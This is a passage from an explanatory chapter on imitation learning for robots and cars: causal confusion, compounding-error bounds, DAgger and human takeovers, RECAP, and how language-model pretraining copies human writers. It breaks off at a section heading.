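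Relying on history is not a fault in itself. *WorldToken* (2026) describes 50 policies trained with ten steps of history. All 50 did worse when the researchers cut this to one or two steps at test time, while five steps preserved most of their performance. But some of the loss came from testing the policies with less history than they were trained on. In one setting, policies trained with ten steps and tested with one succeeded 28% of the time, while policies trained and tested with one step succeeded 47% of the time. Cutting a policy's memory only at test time therefore exaggerates how much the task requires memory.

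### Masking objects at random

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) introduces OREO, which hides whole objects at random during training so that the policy can't depend on any one of them. OREO first trains a network to encode each image as a grid of codes from a list of 512. Similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes. While the policy trains, OREO drops each code with a probability of one half and blanks every part of the grid that has it. It blanks nothing once training ends. The method needs no experiments, hints or knowledge of the cue.

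On 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, OREO raised the average score from 73% to 106% of a human player's, but the median only from 44% to 51%. It did worse than plain cloning on two games, Asterix (181 points against 292) and Breakout (4.2 against 5.7). Breakout has a single small ball, and hiding it half the time may have hurt performance more than the protection against spurious cues helped.

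Pfrommer and colleagues object that random masking only weakens a policy's attention to a spurious cue. A car trained this way would learn to brake for the sign when the brake light is hidden and for the light when the sign is hidden, and it might still use both when both are visible. Hints such as human gaze can help distinguish the real cue from the spurious one. In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' tests on 15 of these altered games, OREO improved on plain cloning by an average of 11%, gaze by 27%, and the two combined by 29%.

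### Whether a remedy works on other cues

The best direct evidence of how well the subset search carries over comes from Wen and colleagues' robots, where it failed even on another form of the same cue. The search had found the cue when the previous action was a separate input. When the previous action could only be inferred from two observations, the search scored below the plain clone on all four tasks where it could run, despite 100 trial runs. Wen and colleagues believe that it failed to separate the variables.

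An engineer has to name the cue that the adversary removes, so each new cue requires a new adversary. The adversary could also harm a diffusion policy that already neglects its past actions. OREO and the gaze method are more general because they work on anything that occupies its own part of the image. Each improved on plain cloning by an average of 13% on the ordinary versions of the 15 games, without the printed action. The gains are modest, and nothing suggests that either method would fix a policy that ignores its instructions.

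DAgger worked on both the cue inserted into MountainCar and Wen and colleagues' implicit cue, without anyone having to identify the cue. But it required asking the demonstrator up to tens of thousands of questions, and 500,000 for the humanoid.

### What a perfect method would leave in place

If one of these methods worked perfectly, the clone would respond to the same things as the demonstrator and in the same way, which includes rolling through stop signs. Drivers roll through because the road is empty, so the empty road is a true cause of their behavior and a correct method has to keep it as a cue. Hiding the side roads from the clone could improve its compliance, but the clone would then be unable to see cross-traffic. Compliance could improve because most of the vehicles that Bicycle Colorado watched stopped properly, so a clone that couldn't tell an empty junction from a busy one, and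 always took the most likely action, would stop every time.

Hints such as gaze have the same limit. A driver who is about to roll through a stop sign may look down the side street and barely glance at the sign, so a network trained with gaze data would learn to do the same. A reward that penalized rolled stops would not fix the subset search either, because the search can only choose among policies trained to predict what the drivers did.

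Guo and colleagues saw a mild case of this in the small network that learned corrections from a human operator. Hiding the large policy's action removed the shortcut, but the network then also learned the operator's pace, which was slow near the target because people make fine adjustments in small steps. At that point, the robot placed the soft pad successfully 77.5% of the time, and it reached 95% only after the researchers rewrote the training targets to keep the operator's path but not the speed.

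## How small errors compound

A clone that responds to all the right things can still make small steering errors. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learned to steer in a racing game by fitting a linear formula from screen images to a person's steering angles. Its errors on held-out recordings were close to its training errors, so it hadn't overfitted, and a linear formula was adequate for the task. Yet the car failed three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra training data stopped it from falling off the track. Its errors compounded because each mistake took the car further from the views in its training images.

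### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a run consists of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and write J(π) for the expected total cost of a policy π. Let ε be the clone's average probability of choosing a different action from the demonstrator, measured in situations that the demonstrator reached. If π_D is the demonstrator's policy, then

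$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_D) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal version of the argument:

1. Until its first mistake, the clone has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in a situation that the demonstrator could have reached. If its error rate there at step *t* is ε_t, the probability that its first mistake comes at step *t* is at most ε_t.
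2. In the worst case, the clone is lost from then on. It pays the full cost of 1 for that step and every later one, which makes T − *t* + 1 steps.
3. Adding up the steps gives the bound, because the individual error rates sum to Tε:

$$T\varepsilon_1 + (T-1)\varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_T \;\le\; T(\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_T) = T^2\varepsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound on the extra cost is 10. If errors did not lead to further errors, the extra cost would be at most 0.1. Doubling the run length quadruples the bound. At 1,000 steps the bound equals the highest possible cost, so it is uninformative for longer runs.

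Some policies reach the bound. For example, a car may have to pick the correct road at a fork on its first step and face no other difficult decisions. The clone picks the wrong road in 10% of runs, and in those runs it incurs a cost of 1 on each of the 100 steps. Its error rate averages only 0.001 per step, but its expected extra cost is 10 if the demonstrator's cost is zero. In general, such a clone has a total cost of (1 − εT)J(π_D) + T²ε. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the same formula for Ross and Bagnell's own example.

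If mistakes are equally likely at every step, many come too late to do much damage, and a clone that never recovers would have an expected extra cost of 4.9. Bagnell suggests thinking of T as how long one mistake can affect what follows, rather than as the number of decisions in the run. If the car instead gets back on course within five steps of a mistake, the expected extra cost falls to about 0.5.

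The bound describes what a policy with a given error rate could do, which may differ from what cloning produces. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that on Ross and Bagnell's example, behavior cloning matches the demonstrator after a single demonstration. But they construct harder problems in which the performance gap between learner and demonstrator grows quadratically for every learning method, even one that can query the demonstrator.

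### When longer runs do no extra harm

The bound treats the error rate as fixed, but longer demonstrations also reveal more about the demonstrator. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) discusses a result by Foster, Block and Misra (2024), who showed that, under several conditions, longer runs may do no harm if the clone trains on the log-probability objective.

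A simplified version of the reasoning counts whole runs instead of steps. Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner picks any rule that fits all *n* demonstrations from a list of M candidates that includes the demonstrator's own. A rule that would disagree with the demonstrator at least once in a share *p* of runs has a probability of (1 − *p*)^n of fitting every demonstration, which is at most e^(−pn). The probability that any rule this bad survives is therefore at most M times as large. So with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule satisfies

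$$p \le \frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidate rules, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 1%, the clone makes a mistake in at most 1.8% of runs. The formula doesn't include the number of steps, so this limit is the same for runs of 100 steps and 10,000. Even if a single mistake ruins the whole run, the clone's extra loss is at most 1.8% of the highest possible loss.

This argument holds only if the same rule applies at every step. If the demonstrator could follow a different rule at each step, the number of candidates would multiply with every step, ln M would grow in proportion to T, and the quadratic growth would return. Rajaraman and colleagues study policies of that kind, so their result does not contradict Foster, Block and Misra's.

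The list of candidate rules must also include the demonstrator's, or the learner may have none that fits. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) notes that this requirement can fail on physical robots, because wear and manufacturing differences change how they move. A robot may be unable to reproduce a demonstration recorded on another robot of the same make and model.

### Why steering is harder to copy than a choice between options

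A clone can match a driver's decision to brake or not, but it will almost never output the driver's exact steering angle. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that even for simple smooth functions, a learner can get very close to the right value everywhere and still almost never match it exactly. If every mismatch counts as an error, the learner's error rate is 1, and the quadratic bound becomes useless.

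For continuous actions, the important question is whether small differences grow or shrink. Suppose a car is *x* centimetres from the middle of its lane, and the clone adds a new error of *e* centimetres at each step:

$$x_{t+1} = g\,x_t + e$$

If the clone corrects a fifth of its offset at each step, *g* is 0.8, and errors of 1 cm per step never take the car more than 5 cm off center. If it doesn't correct at all, *g* is 1 and the car is a metre off after 100 steps. If its response makes each offset 5% larger, the formula gives 26 metres.

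Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this kind of growth can happen even in a system that is easier to control than a pole balanced on end, one where disturbances die away both by themselves and under the demonstrator's control.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in every demonstration. In both, the demonstrator keeps one quantity at zero, so the recordings never show how to respond when it isn't zero. The strength of the clone's response, a single number *a*, is therefore a guess. For one choice of constants, each step multiplies the quantity's offset from zero by 1.4 + *a* in one system and by *a* − 0.9 in the other. The offset shrinks in the first system only if *a* is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in the second only if *a* is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value works for both. With the best compromise, −0.25, the offset grows by 15% per step in either system and is over a thousand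 times larger after 50 steps.

Doing nothing would have been safe in both systems. But the clone has to copy the recorded actions, and in one system those actions cancel the effect that made disturbances die away.

The general result covers every method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a simple policy, meaning one that responds smoothly to the current situation, ignores the past, and is either not random or equally random everywhere. For some systems, the policy's error when acting exceeds the error achievable in the demonstrator's situations by a factor that grows like 1.05^T over T steps, up to a limit. For 100 steps, 1.05^T is about 130. If disturbances grow when the system is left alone, the factor can grow like 2^T, and more complex policies don't help.

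These results are compatible with Foster, Block and Misra's result, because that result depends on the learner matching the demonstrator's actions exactly. Rounding steering angles to a fixed list of values could make exact matches possible, but the rounding errors could then compound in the same way.

Simchowitz and colleagues' result is also about the worst case. They prove that some well-behaved systems are this hard to imitate, but don't show how common those systems are. Spencer and colleagues' plain clones came close to the demonstrator on simulated robots with continuous actions, which suggests that many ordinary tasks are easier. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path.

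### Why skilled demonstrators can teach recovery badly

Skilled demonstrators rarely produce widely spread recordings. A driver who never leaves the middle of the lane never shows how to return to it.

A simple statistical model shows how much this matters. Suppose a driver steers back in proportion to the car's offset, with some random variation of size σ, and a clone estimates the strength of this response from N recorded moments. If *s* is the typical size of the offsets in the recordings, the standard error of the estimate is approximately

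$$\frac{\sigma}{s\sqrt{N}}$$

A careful driver who typically stays within 2 cm of the center would have to supply 100 times as many recordings as a driver who wanders by 20 cm to teach the steering correction equally well. Filtering out untidy demonstrations can therefore produce a clone that recovers worse. Untidy driving is only useful if it includes the correction, because a driver who drifts and stays there teaches the clone to drift.

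In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) call the lack of guarantees against the distribution shift caused by imperfect copying "a central barrier" to using standard imitation learning in systems that need certification. They add that outside disturbances and inaccurate models can also push a system into unfamiliar situations, however well it imitates. Even a perfect clone would therefore need to know how to recover. *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics research by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), still lists recovery among the field's fundamental challenges.

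### Recoveries made by a program

Developers can add recoveries to the training data without asking a person to correct the clone. Dean Pomerleau, who developed the early driving network ALVINN, did this with synthetic data. A program shifts a recorded camera image sideways to show roughly what the camera would have seen if the car had left the middle of its lane. The program then pairs the image with a steering angle that would bring the car back.

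The new steering angle can be calculated from geometry. A car that is *x* metres to the side of its path can rejoin it at a point *L* metres away by following an arc with a curvature of 2*x*/*L*². If the shifted image places the car half a metre off its path and the program aims for a point 20 metres away, the curvature is 0.0025 per metre, which is a gentle turn with a radius of 400 metres.

ChauffeurNet, a driving model that Waymo described in 2018, applied a similar idea to recorded paths. Its developers moved the car off the path the human had driven and fitted a smooth path back to it, so the network trained on both the drift and the correction.

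These methods work well for cars because a program can calculate how to steer back into the lane. It is much harder to calculate how a robot hand should regain its grip on a slipping cup.

### Disturbing the demonstrator

Another way to collect examples of recovery is to disturb the demonstrator's actions during recording. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse a simple version in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. The demonstrator chooses an action, and the system adds a small random push before carrying it out but records the original action. In a car, this would mean adding noise between the steering wheel and the road wheels while recording the steering wheel's position. The pushes move the car off course, and the demonstrator's next actions show how to get back.

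Recording the intended action matters because otherwise the clone would also learn from the random pushes. Zhang and colleagues also keep a share of the demonstrations free of noise, because the pushes change the paths the demonstrator takes, and a clone trained only on noisy demonstrations can have an error that more data does not remove. In the cases they construct, the squared error grows with at least the fourth power of the noise, so doubling the noise multiplies this minimum by 16.

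Random noise is efficient because a system that magnifies the clone's errors in some direction also magnifies the random pushes in that direction. The recordings therefore vary most where the clone most needs to learn a response. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator can stabilize the system and responds smoothly, a single round of recording is enough to keep the clone's errors from growing exponentially, even in systems where uncorrected disturbances grow.

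In tests on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, adding enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that collect data over several rounds. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than two of those methods, including DAgger. Adding noise to a real car in traffic would be dangerous, so drivers would have to record such demonstrations on a test track or in a simulator.

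### Committing to several actions at once

Many robot policies predict a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry out several of them before taking a new observation. Zhang and colleagues show that this can reduce errors when the system settles by itself, even though the policy ignores new observations during those actions.

A clone that looks at every step also reacts to its own errors at every step, and if it reacts badly it can magnify them. While it carries out a chunk, it can't react, so the system's own stability has time to shrink the error. Suppose that each new look at worst triples the current error, and that the error then shrinks by 10% per step until the next look. With *ℓ* steps between looks, the error after each chunk is multiplied by

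$$3 \times 0.9^{\ell}$$

If the clone makes a new observation at every step, the error grows 2.7-fold per step. With chunks of 11 steps, the factor falls to 0.94, so the error shrinks. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the required chunk length grows only logarithmically with how strongly the policy and the system can magnify errors.

The policy must carry out the chunk to get this protection. If it predicts ten actions but performs only the first before looking again, it gets none. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, Zhang and colleagues kept the trained policies the same and changed only how many of the predicted actions the robot carried out. Carrying out slightly more of them raised the success rate sharply. The policies received the full state of the simulation, so chunking can't have helped only by compensating for hidden information.

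Simchowitz and colleagues found the same pattern on a system built to be hard to imitate. With ordinary cloning, errors grew rapidly, and the policy got worse at acting during training even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Policies that carried out chunks of four or eight actions did better, and their errors didn't grow exponentially.

Chunking suits robot arms because they often have a built-in controller that moves the arm to a commanded position and returns it there after a disturbance. A car does not return to its lane on its own. If it is pointing one degree off course at 50 km/h and the wheel is held straight, it moves about 24 cm further sideways every second. Carrying out a chunk of 11 actions at ten per second would also mean driving 15 metres at that speed without reacting to anything new.

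### A clone that never drifts

All these methods help the clone stay close to what the demonstrator would have done. They reduce the extra cost in Ross and Bagnell's bound but leave the demonstrator's own cost, J(π_D), unchanged. Suppose each rolled stop has a cost of 1, a route has 20 stop signs, and drivers fail to stop properly at 44.5% of them, as in Bicycle Colorado's recordings. The drivers then average 8.9 violations per trip, so J(π_D) is 8.9. A clone that samples from exactly the same action probabilities has no extra cost, but it also averages 8.9 violations per trip.

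Adding recovery examples doesn't correct the driver's violations either. If the driver rolls through a stop sign, shifting the recorded images teaches the car to return to the driver's path, which crosses the stop line without a stop. The driver will still roll through when random pushes disturb the steering, and a clone that predicts actions in chunks can predict the whole roll as one chunk.

Fixing the drift could even increase the number of violations, because a car that leaves the road halfway through its trip never reaches the remaining stop signs. If every trip ended that way and the signs were evenly spaced, a clone that stayed on the road would roll through about twice as many signs.

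## What human correction during training repairs and what it leaves

Shifted images and random pushes prepare a clone for situations that its developers expect it to reach. Interactive correction covers the situations it does reach, because the learner itself acts while a person supplies the right actions. Researchers call the result on-policy data, meaning data from situations that the policy in training produced. The best-known method is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011:

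1. Record a demonstrator doing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let that policy do the task, and save every situation it reaches.
3. Have the demonstrator label each of these situations with the action they would have taken.
4. Add the labels to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

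In the early rounds, the demonstrator can also control a random share of the steps, because a poor first policy may otherwise fill the dataset with situations that never arise under later policies.

### A cost that grows in proportion to the run

Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough data and enough rounds, at least one of DAgger's policies satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_D) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

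The factor *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes control immediately afterwards. The term ε_N is the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve on the situations from all N rounds, and O(1) is a constant that doesn't depend on the run length T. If *u* stays fixed, the extra cost grows in proportion to T, while the worst case for behavior cloning grows with T².

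The proof compares runs in which the learner acts for the first *t* steps and the demonstrator finishes. Letting the learner act for one more step changes one decision, which adds at most *u* to the cost if the two disagree and nothing if they agree. Going from a run entirely by the demonstrator to one entirely by the learner takes *T* such changes, so the total extra cost is at most *u* times the expected number of disagreements.

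Suppose T is 100 and the error rate is 0.001. If the demonstrator can undo any mistake within five steps, with a penalty of at most 1 per step, the main term is 0.5, compared with 10 for cloning. But if the car has taken the wrong road at a fork and even the demonstrator can't get back, *u* is 100 and the main term is 10, the same as for cloning. The comparison also slightly favors DAgger because it uses the same error rate for both methods, although the rates come from different situations. A policy trained to match the demonstrator in the ditch as well as in the lane may make more errors than one trained only on the lane.

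Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart. Earlier, a linear steering formula had kept falling off the track even when trained on more recordings, because the person's laps were all much alike. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round. Its policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. At five images per second, labelling 15 rounds takes about 50 minutes.

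A second test used Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the demonstrator. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its recordings never showed what to do right next to one, and the clone often got stuck there. DAgger's early policies also got stuck, but the program then labelled those positions, and later policies learned to get free.

### Why correction breaks a spurious cue

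Correction can also fix the car that brakes only when its own brake light is already on. In the original recording of 100 frames, the rule "brake if the light is on" was wrong only once. A clone that follows this rule drives past the sign without slowing, so it covers the braking distance in about half the time the driver took, 15 frames instead of 30. In all 15, the light is off and the demonstrator's label is "brake", so the rule is wrong every time.

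After one round, the dataset has 185 frames. The brake-light rule is wrong in 16 of them, while a rule based on the distance to the sign is never wrong. Each further round adds more frames that break the brake-light rule as long as the clone keeps making the mistake, and nobody has to work out that the light is the problem. The drawback is that DAgger needed a large number of labels in the comparisons with subset search.

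Correction reduces drift for a similar reason. When the clone is half a metre out of its lane, the label shows how to steer back, and most such labels come from the places where this clone tends to drift.

### Taking over instead of labelling

DAgger requires people to choose steering angles for a car that may not respond to them. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that people rely on feedback from a vehicle to control it well. If the computer never carries out their commands, they get no feedback. If control switches randomly between the person and the computer, the steering seems to lag, and people may change how they drive or overcorrect. The labels then no longer show how the person would normally drive.

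In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches the learner drive and takes over when the situation looks unsafe. The person has sole control until they hand it back, and the system records labels only during that time. This assumes that people can spot danger and react quickly, and Kelly and colleagues say the method is unsuitable for tasks where people can't.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with stationary cars roughly every 30 metres. Every method started from a clone trained on 10,000 labels and then got up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. On a real test car with simulated obstacles, plain cloning had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that there was too little driving for firm conclusions. In simulation, DAgger became unstable in later rounds,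 when the human had control less often. They suspect that the labels got worse because the car seemed slow to respond to the human's steering.

Takeovers make labels more natural but can also make them less informative. When a driver takes over from the car that brakes only when its brake light is already on, they press the pedal, and the light comes on one frame later. The takeover therefore adds only one frame labeled "brake" with the sign near and the light off, where DAgger added 15. The clone should also have been braking in the frames before the takeover, but these get no label.

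Human correction can come too late when a mistake happens well before its visible consequence. *π∗0.6* (2025), an announcement by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's portafilter at the wrong angle and only later struggles to insert it. If a person takes over at the machine, the robot may learn to recover from a bad grasp, but the recording won't show how to grasp the portafilter correctly.

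### When people step in, and how well they do

Supervisors also vary in how soon they react. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models this with a threshold on the policy's error. A focused supervisor has a low threshold and steps in promptly, while a distracted one responds only to critical errors or misses them altogether. When the takeover comes later, a longer stretch goes unlabelled and emergencies make up more of the data.

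*Q-OIL* (2026) studied eight people with remote-control experience as they supervised a simulated robot arm learning three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress. Relative to the length of an ideal run, their takeovers were less efficient than their demonstrations, perhaps because a takeover starts from a position the person would never have chosen. The study also compared each human action with the one the robot would have taken, using an estimate of how well the task could still go after each. The human's action was better in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, so treating every correction as right would often teach the robot a worse action than its own.

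*ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, cites evidence that a mismatch at the moment of human takeover can make the robot's posture jump and leave it performing worse afterwards. The paper therefore treats takeovers as data of mixed quality.

Experience changes what prompts people to intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a robot that explored a space by itself. Novices waited for clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping. One experienced participant stepped in because the robot was navigating inefficiently, and some novices started to do the same over time. Two supervisors watching the same policy could therefore produce quite different datasets.

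### Letting the learner ask

Other methods have the learner request help, so that nobody has to watch constantly. Kelly and colleagues describe EnsembleDAgger as training several networks on the same task and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty. The learner acts only while this uncertainty is below a threshold. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) requests help based on how novel and how risky a situation is, within a limit on how much of the human's attention it uses.

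These methods assume that the learner is uncertain where it is likely to fail. Kelly and colleagues found some support for this. They measured the networks' uncertainty when people took over, and used the average from the last quarter of takeovers as a threshold. The trained car collided 12 times as often when it started in situations above the threshold as when it started below it, even though all the starting positions were fairly similar.

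Disagreement among the networks does not reliably catch habits that demonstrators share, though. If nearly every driver rolled through the stop sign, all the networks will predict rolling through it, and the system won't request a correction.

### Corrections combined with the robot's own experience

Physical Intelligence combined corrections with reinforcement learning in π∗0.6, a version of its general-purpose robot model. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) describe the method, RECAP, in *π∗0.6*. They first train a value function, a network that predicts from the scene how the attempt will turn out. Each step subtracts 1 point, and failure brings a large penalty. In a successful attempt, the value is therefore minus the number of steps remaining.

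The advantage of an action measures whether things went better than predicted. If V is the value function and *r* the reward at each step, then

$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

After pretraining, the advantage is computed over N = 50 steps. Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs 400 more steps to finish, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. The advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, because the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the second prediction were 380, the advantage would be −30.

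The policy trains on both good and bad actions. Each action's input includes "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on a threshold set for each task. During deployment, the input always contains "positive". These labels partly make up for what takeovers miss, since the value function can mark a bad grasp as negative even if nobody stepped in until later.

Amin and colleagues make an exception for human corrections, which they always label positive. They acknowledge that operators can't guarantee the best behavior and that stepping in can be disruptive. *Q-OIL*'s results suggest that many of these labels could be wrong, although its participants may have been less skilled than the company's operators.

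An earlier version of the paper, *π∗0.6* (2025), lists how many attempts the robots made:

| Task | Attempts without help | Attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 per round | none |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 |
| Making espresso | 414 | 429 |
| Assembling boxes | 600 per round | 360 per round |

It doesn't give the total hours of human supervision. If each corrected box attempt lasted the full ten minutes allowed in the test, one round would take 60 hours.

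The final version completed more than twice as many tasks per hour on espresso and varied laundry as the same model after training on demonstrations for each task, with about half as many failures. It succeeded over 90% of the time on everything except varied laundry. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds without corrections raised successes per hour by 50%. Operators found it hard to provide useful corrections as the robot approached their speed. Takeovers therefore seem most useful for large mistakes, while the robot's own attempts improve its speed.

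In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, which the earlier policy often failed to do. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues attribute this to the robot's own attempts alone, but the appendix to the 2025 version lists 658 attempts with corrections for this test, so human help may have contributed.

### Correcting a robot already at work

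All these methods collect a batch of data and then retrain the policy. In November 2026 work on online residual imitation, Guo and colleagues instead update a small correcting network, the residual head, after each takeover, while the operator continues to supervise. A quarter of each training batch comes from the latest episode with a takeover, so corrections take effect quickly.

They tested this on a real robot arm that had to insert three types of plug into a power strip, with ten trials per type:

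| Method | Human time | Successes in 30 trials |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 trained on demonstrations | 5 hours | 3 |
| π0.5 retrained with HG-DAgger | 2 further hours | 6 |
| HIL-SERL, reinforcement learning with human help | 2 hours | 1 |
| π0.5 with the residual head | 2 further hours | 16 |

The gap between 16 and 6 successes is unlikely to be due to chance, although 30 trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Part of the gap may arise because HG-DAgger mixed the new data with the original demonstrations, while the head learned its corrections only from takeovers. At a robotics competition, the method raised the average overlap between a soft pad and its target area from 43.7% to 75.1%.

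Guo and colleagues also corrected GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model they could not retrain, by writing the robot's positions at the start and end of each takeover into the model's next prompt. Two or three takeovers were often enough to mostly stop a given failure. In a simulated task of putting a mug in a microwave, the success rate rose from 94.8% to 99.6%. The approach doesn't work for fine movements that need continuous correction.

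### Habits that the corrector shares

Human correction during training doesn't guarantee that a car will stop at a stop sign. DAgger only limits how much worse the clone can perform than the demonstrator, and a demonstrator who rolls through empty junctions will label the clone's rolling as correct. If the clone stops fully, the demonstrator will label the correct action as "keep moving", and training on that label will make lawful stops rarer.

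Takeovers could work better, because people may hold a machine to a stricter standard than they follow themselves. A paid safety driver has less reason to hurry than a commuter, and may object to a rolling stop they would have made in their own car. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 approaches with 5 full stops, and a supervisor takes over at one in five of the clone's rolls to make a full stop. HG-DAgger adds that full stop to the dataset but not the other four rolls, so full stops would outnumber rolls after about 5,000 supervised approaches. A clone that takes the most likely action would then begin making full stops.

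This would never happen if the system counted every uncorrected rolling stop as a good example, because rolling stops would accumulate four times as fast as full stops. The residual head does treat actions as acceptable when nobody intervenes, but Guo and colleagues limit the effect by drawing half of each batch from takeovers and giving moments without intervention a weight of 0.3.

The evidence on whether supervisors would object to rolling stops is indirect. The people who supervised robots in *Q-OIL* and the study of operator expertise reacted mainly to a lack of progress. Supervisors with the same instincts might let a car roll through a junction but interrupt a lawful stop at an empty one because the car looks stuck. However, the robot supervisors had no traffic laws to enforce. Tesla's safety drivers in Europe did, but Tesla's figures don't show how many rolling stops they let pass.

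Corrections can also come too late. A supervisor may not be sure that the car will roll through a stop until it reaches the line. At 10 km/h, the car travels almost 3 metres in the second the supervisor might need to react, so the correction would teach it to stop beyond the line.

Developers might not notice that a habit has survived correction. *I3L* (2026) tracks the number of takeovers and the share of time under human control over several rounds. Both figures should fall as a robot improves, but they would also fall if the operator became more tolerant. A habit that never bothered the operator would not affect either figure.

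RECAP would make the policy roll more stops if success meant only arriving safely. Each step subtracts a point, so a rolled stop that saves three seconds at 50 steps per second scores 150 points more than a full stop. The collar test suggests fixing this by counting every drive with a rolled stop as a failure. A policy that almost never stops would still have few successes to learn from, but supervisors could provide them if they were told to take over whenever the car was not going to stop, even if they would have rolled the stop themselves.

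## What language models copy from human text and recorded behavior

People who write text are demonstrators too. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers train a network on a huge collection of text to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. In later stages, they turn this network into an assistant by finetuning it on example answers and using reinforcement learning to reward answers that score well. A fault in the finished model could come from any of these stages.

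### Pretraining as behavior cloning

Foster, Block and Misra, whose result on long runs came up earlier, match the parts of the two problems in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). The state *x* is the prompt and all the tokens so far, and the action *a* is the next token, which joins the end of the text to form the next state:

$$x_{h+1} = (x_h, a_h), \qquad \max_\theta \sum_h \log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid x_h)$$

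Language models are trained to imitate human text, just as the clone at the stop sign is trained to imitate human drivers. The model that scores best on this objective therefore also reproduces people's spelling mistakes and false beliefs as often as people write them.

Errors can also compound. A model's own tokens become part of the text it continues, so an odd sentence can lead to odder ones. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* attributes this compounding to practical difficulties in learning, such as the network's design and the data, rather than to next-token prediction itself. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies the harder case in which no available network can match the writers exactly. In that case, changing the training method can reduce the growth of errors, but there is a limit to what any efficient algorithm can achieve.

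The comparison with driving is weakest here, because a driving recording contains much of what the driver could see, while a page of text omits nearly all of the writer's situation. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) points out that models get no direct evidence of the mental states behind the text. Suppose a doctor reads a patient's blood pressure from a gauge and types it into a note. A language model trained to imitate such notes has only the note so far, so its best prediction spreads probability over plausible readings. When it writes a note itself, it outputs one of those readings and states it as plainly as the doctor did. Clones of the driving program that braked for hidden pedestrians had a similar problem.

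Text also comes from millions of people who contradict one another, so there is no single demonstrator to match.

### Guessing who is writing

A model can predict text better if it works out what kind of person wrote it. Let *w* stand for a kind of writer. The best-scoring prediction is

$$\pi_D(a \mid x) = \sum_w P(w \mid x)\,\pi_w(a \mid x)$$

Here the weights P(*w* | *x*) depend on the text so far, unlike the fixed, equal weights of the demonstrators in the earlier mixture of drivers.

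Suppose half of all programmers are careless and write an insecure database query 90% of the time, while the careful half do so 5% of the time. Without other evidence, the next query in a file has a 47.5% chance of being insecure. If the file already contains one insecure query, its writer is probably careless, and the chance rises to 86%. If it contains one secure query instead, the chance falls to 13%. A language model trained on these programmers' code learns both habits, and the surrounding text largely determines which one it reproduces.

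Andreas tested this idea on an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both sets, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small network on the articles without author labels. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal activity halfway through an article. Setting that activity to the average for one type made the network write that type's statements 89% of the time. Real writers are much harder to sort into types, and Andreas notes that models of the time often failed to write consistently as the intended speaker.

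Researchers call such a stored character a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the hidden traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. The paper describes a common hypothesis that later training assembles the assistant from fragments of many writers' personas, so the assistant inherits whatever values those fragments contain.

### Popular falsehoods

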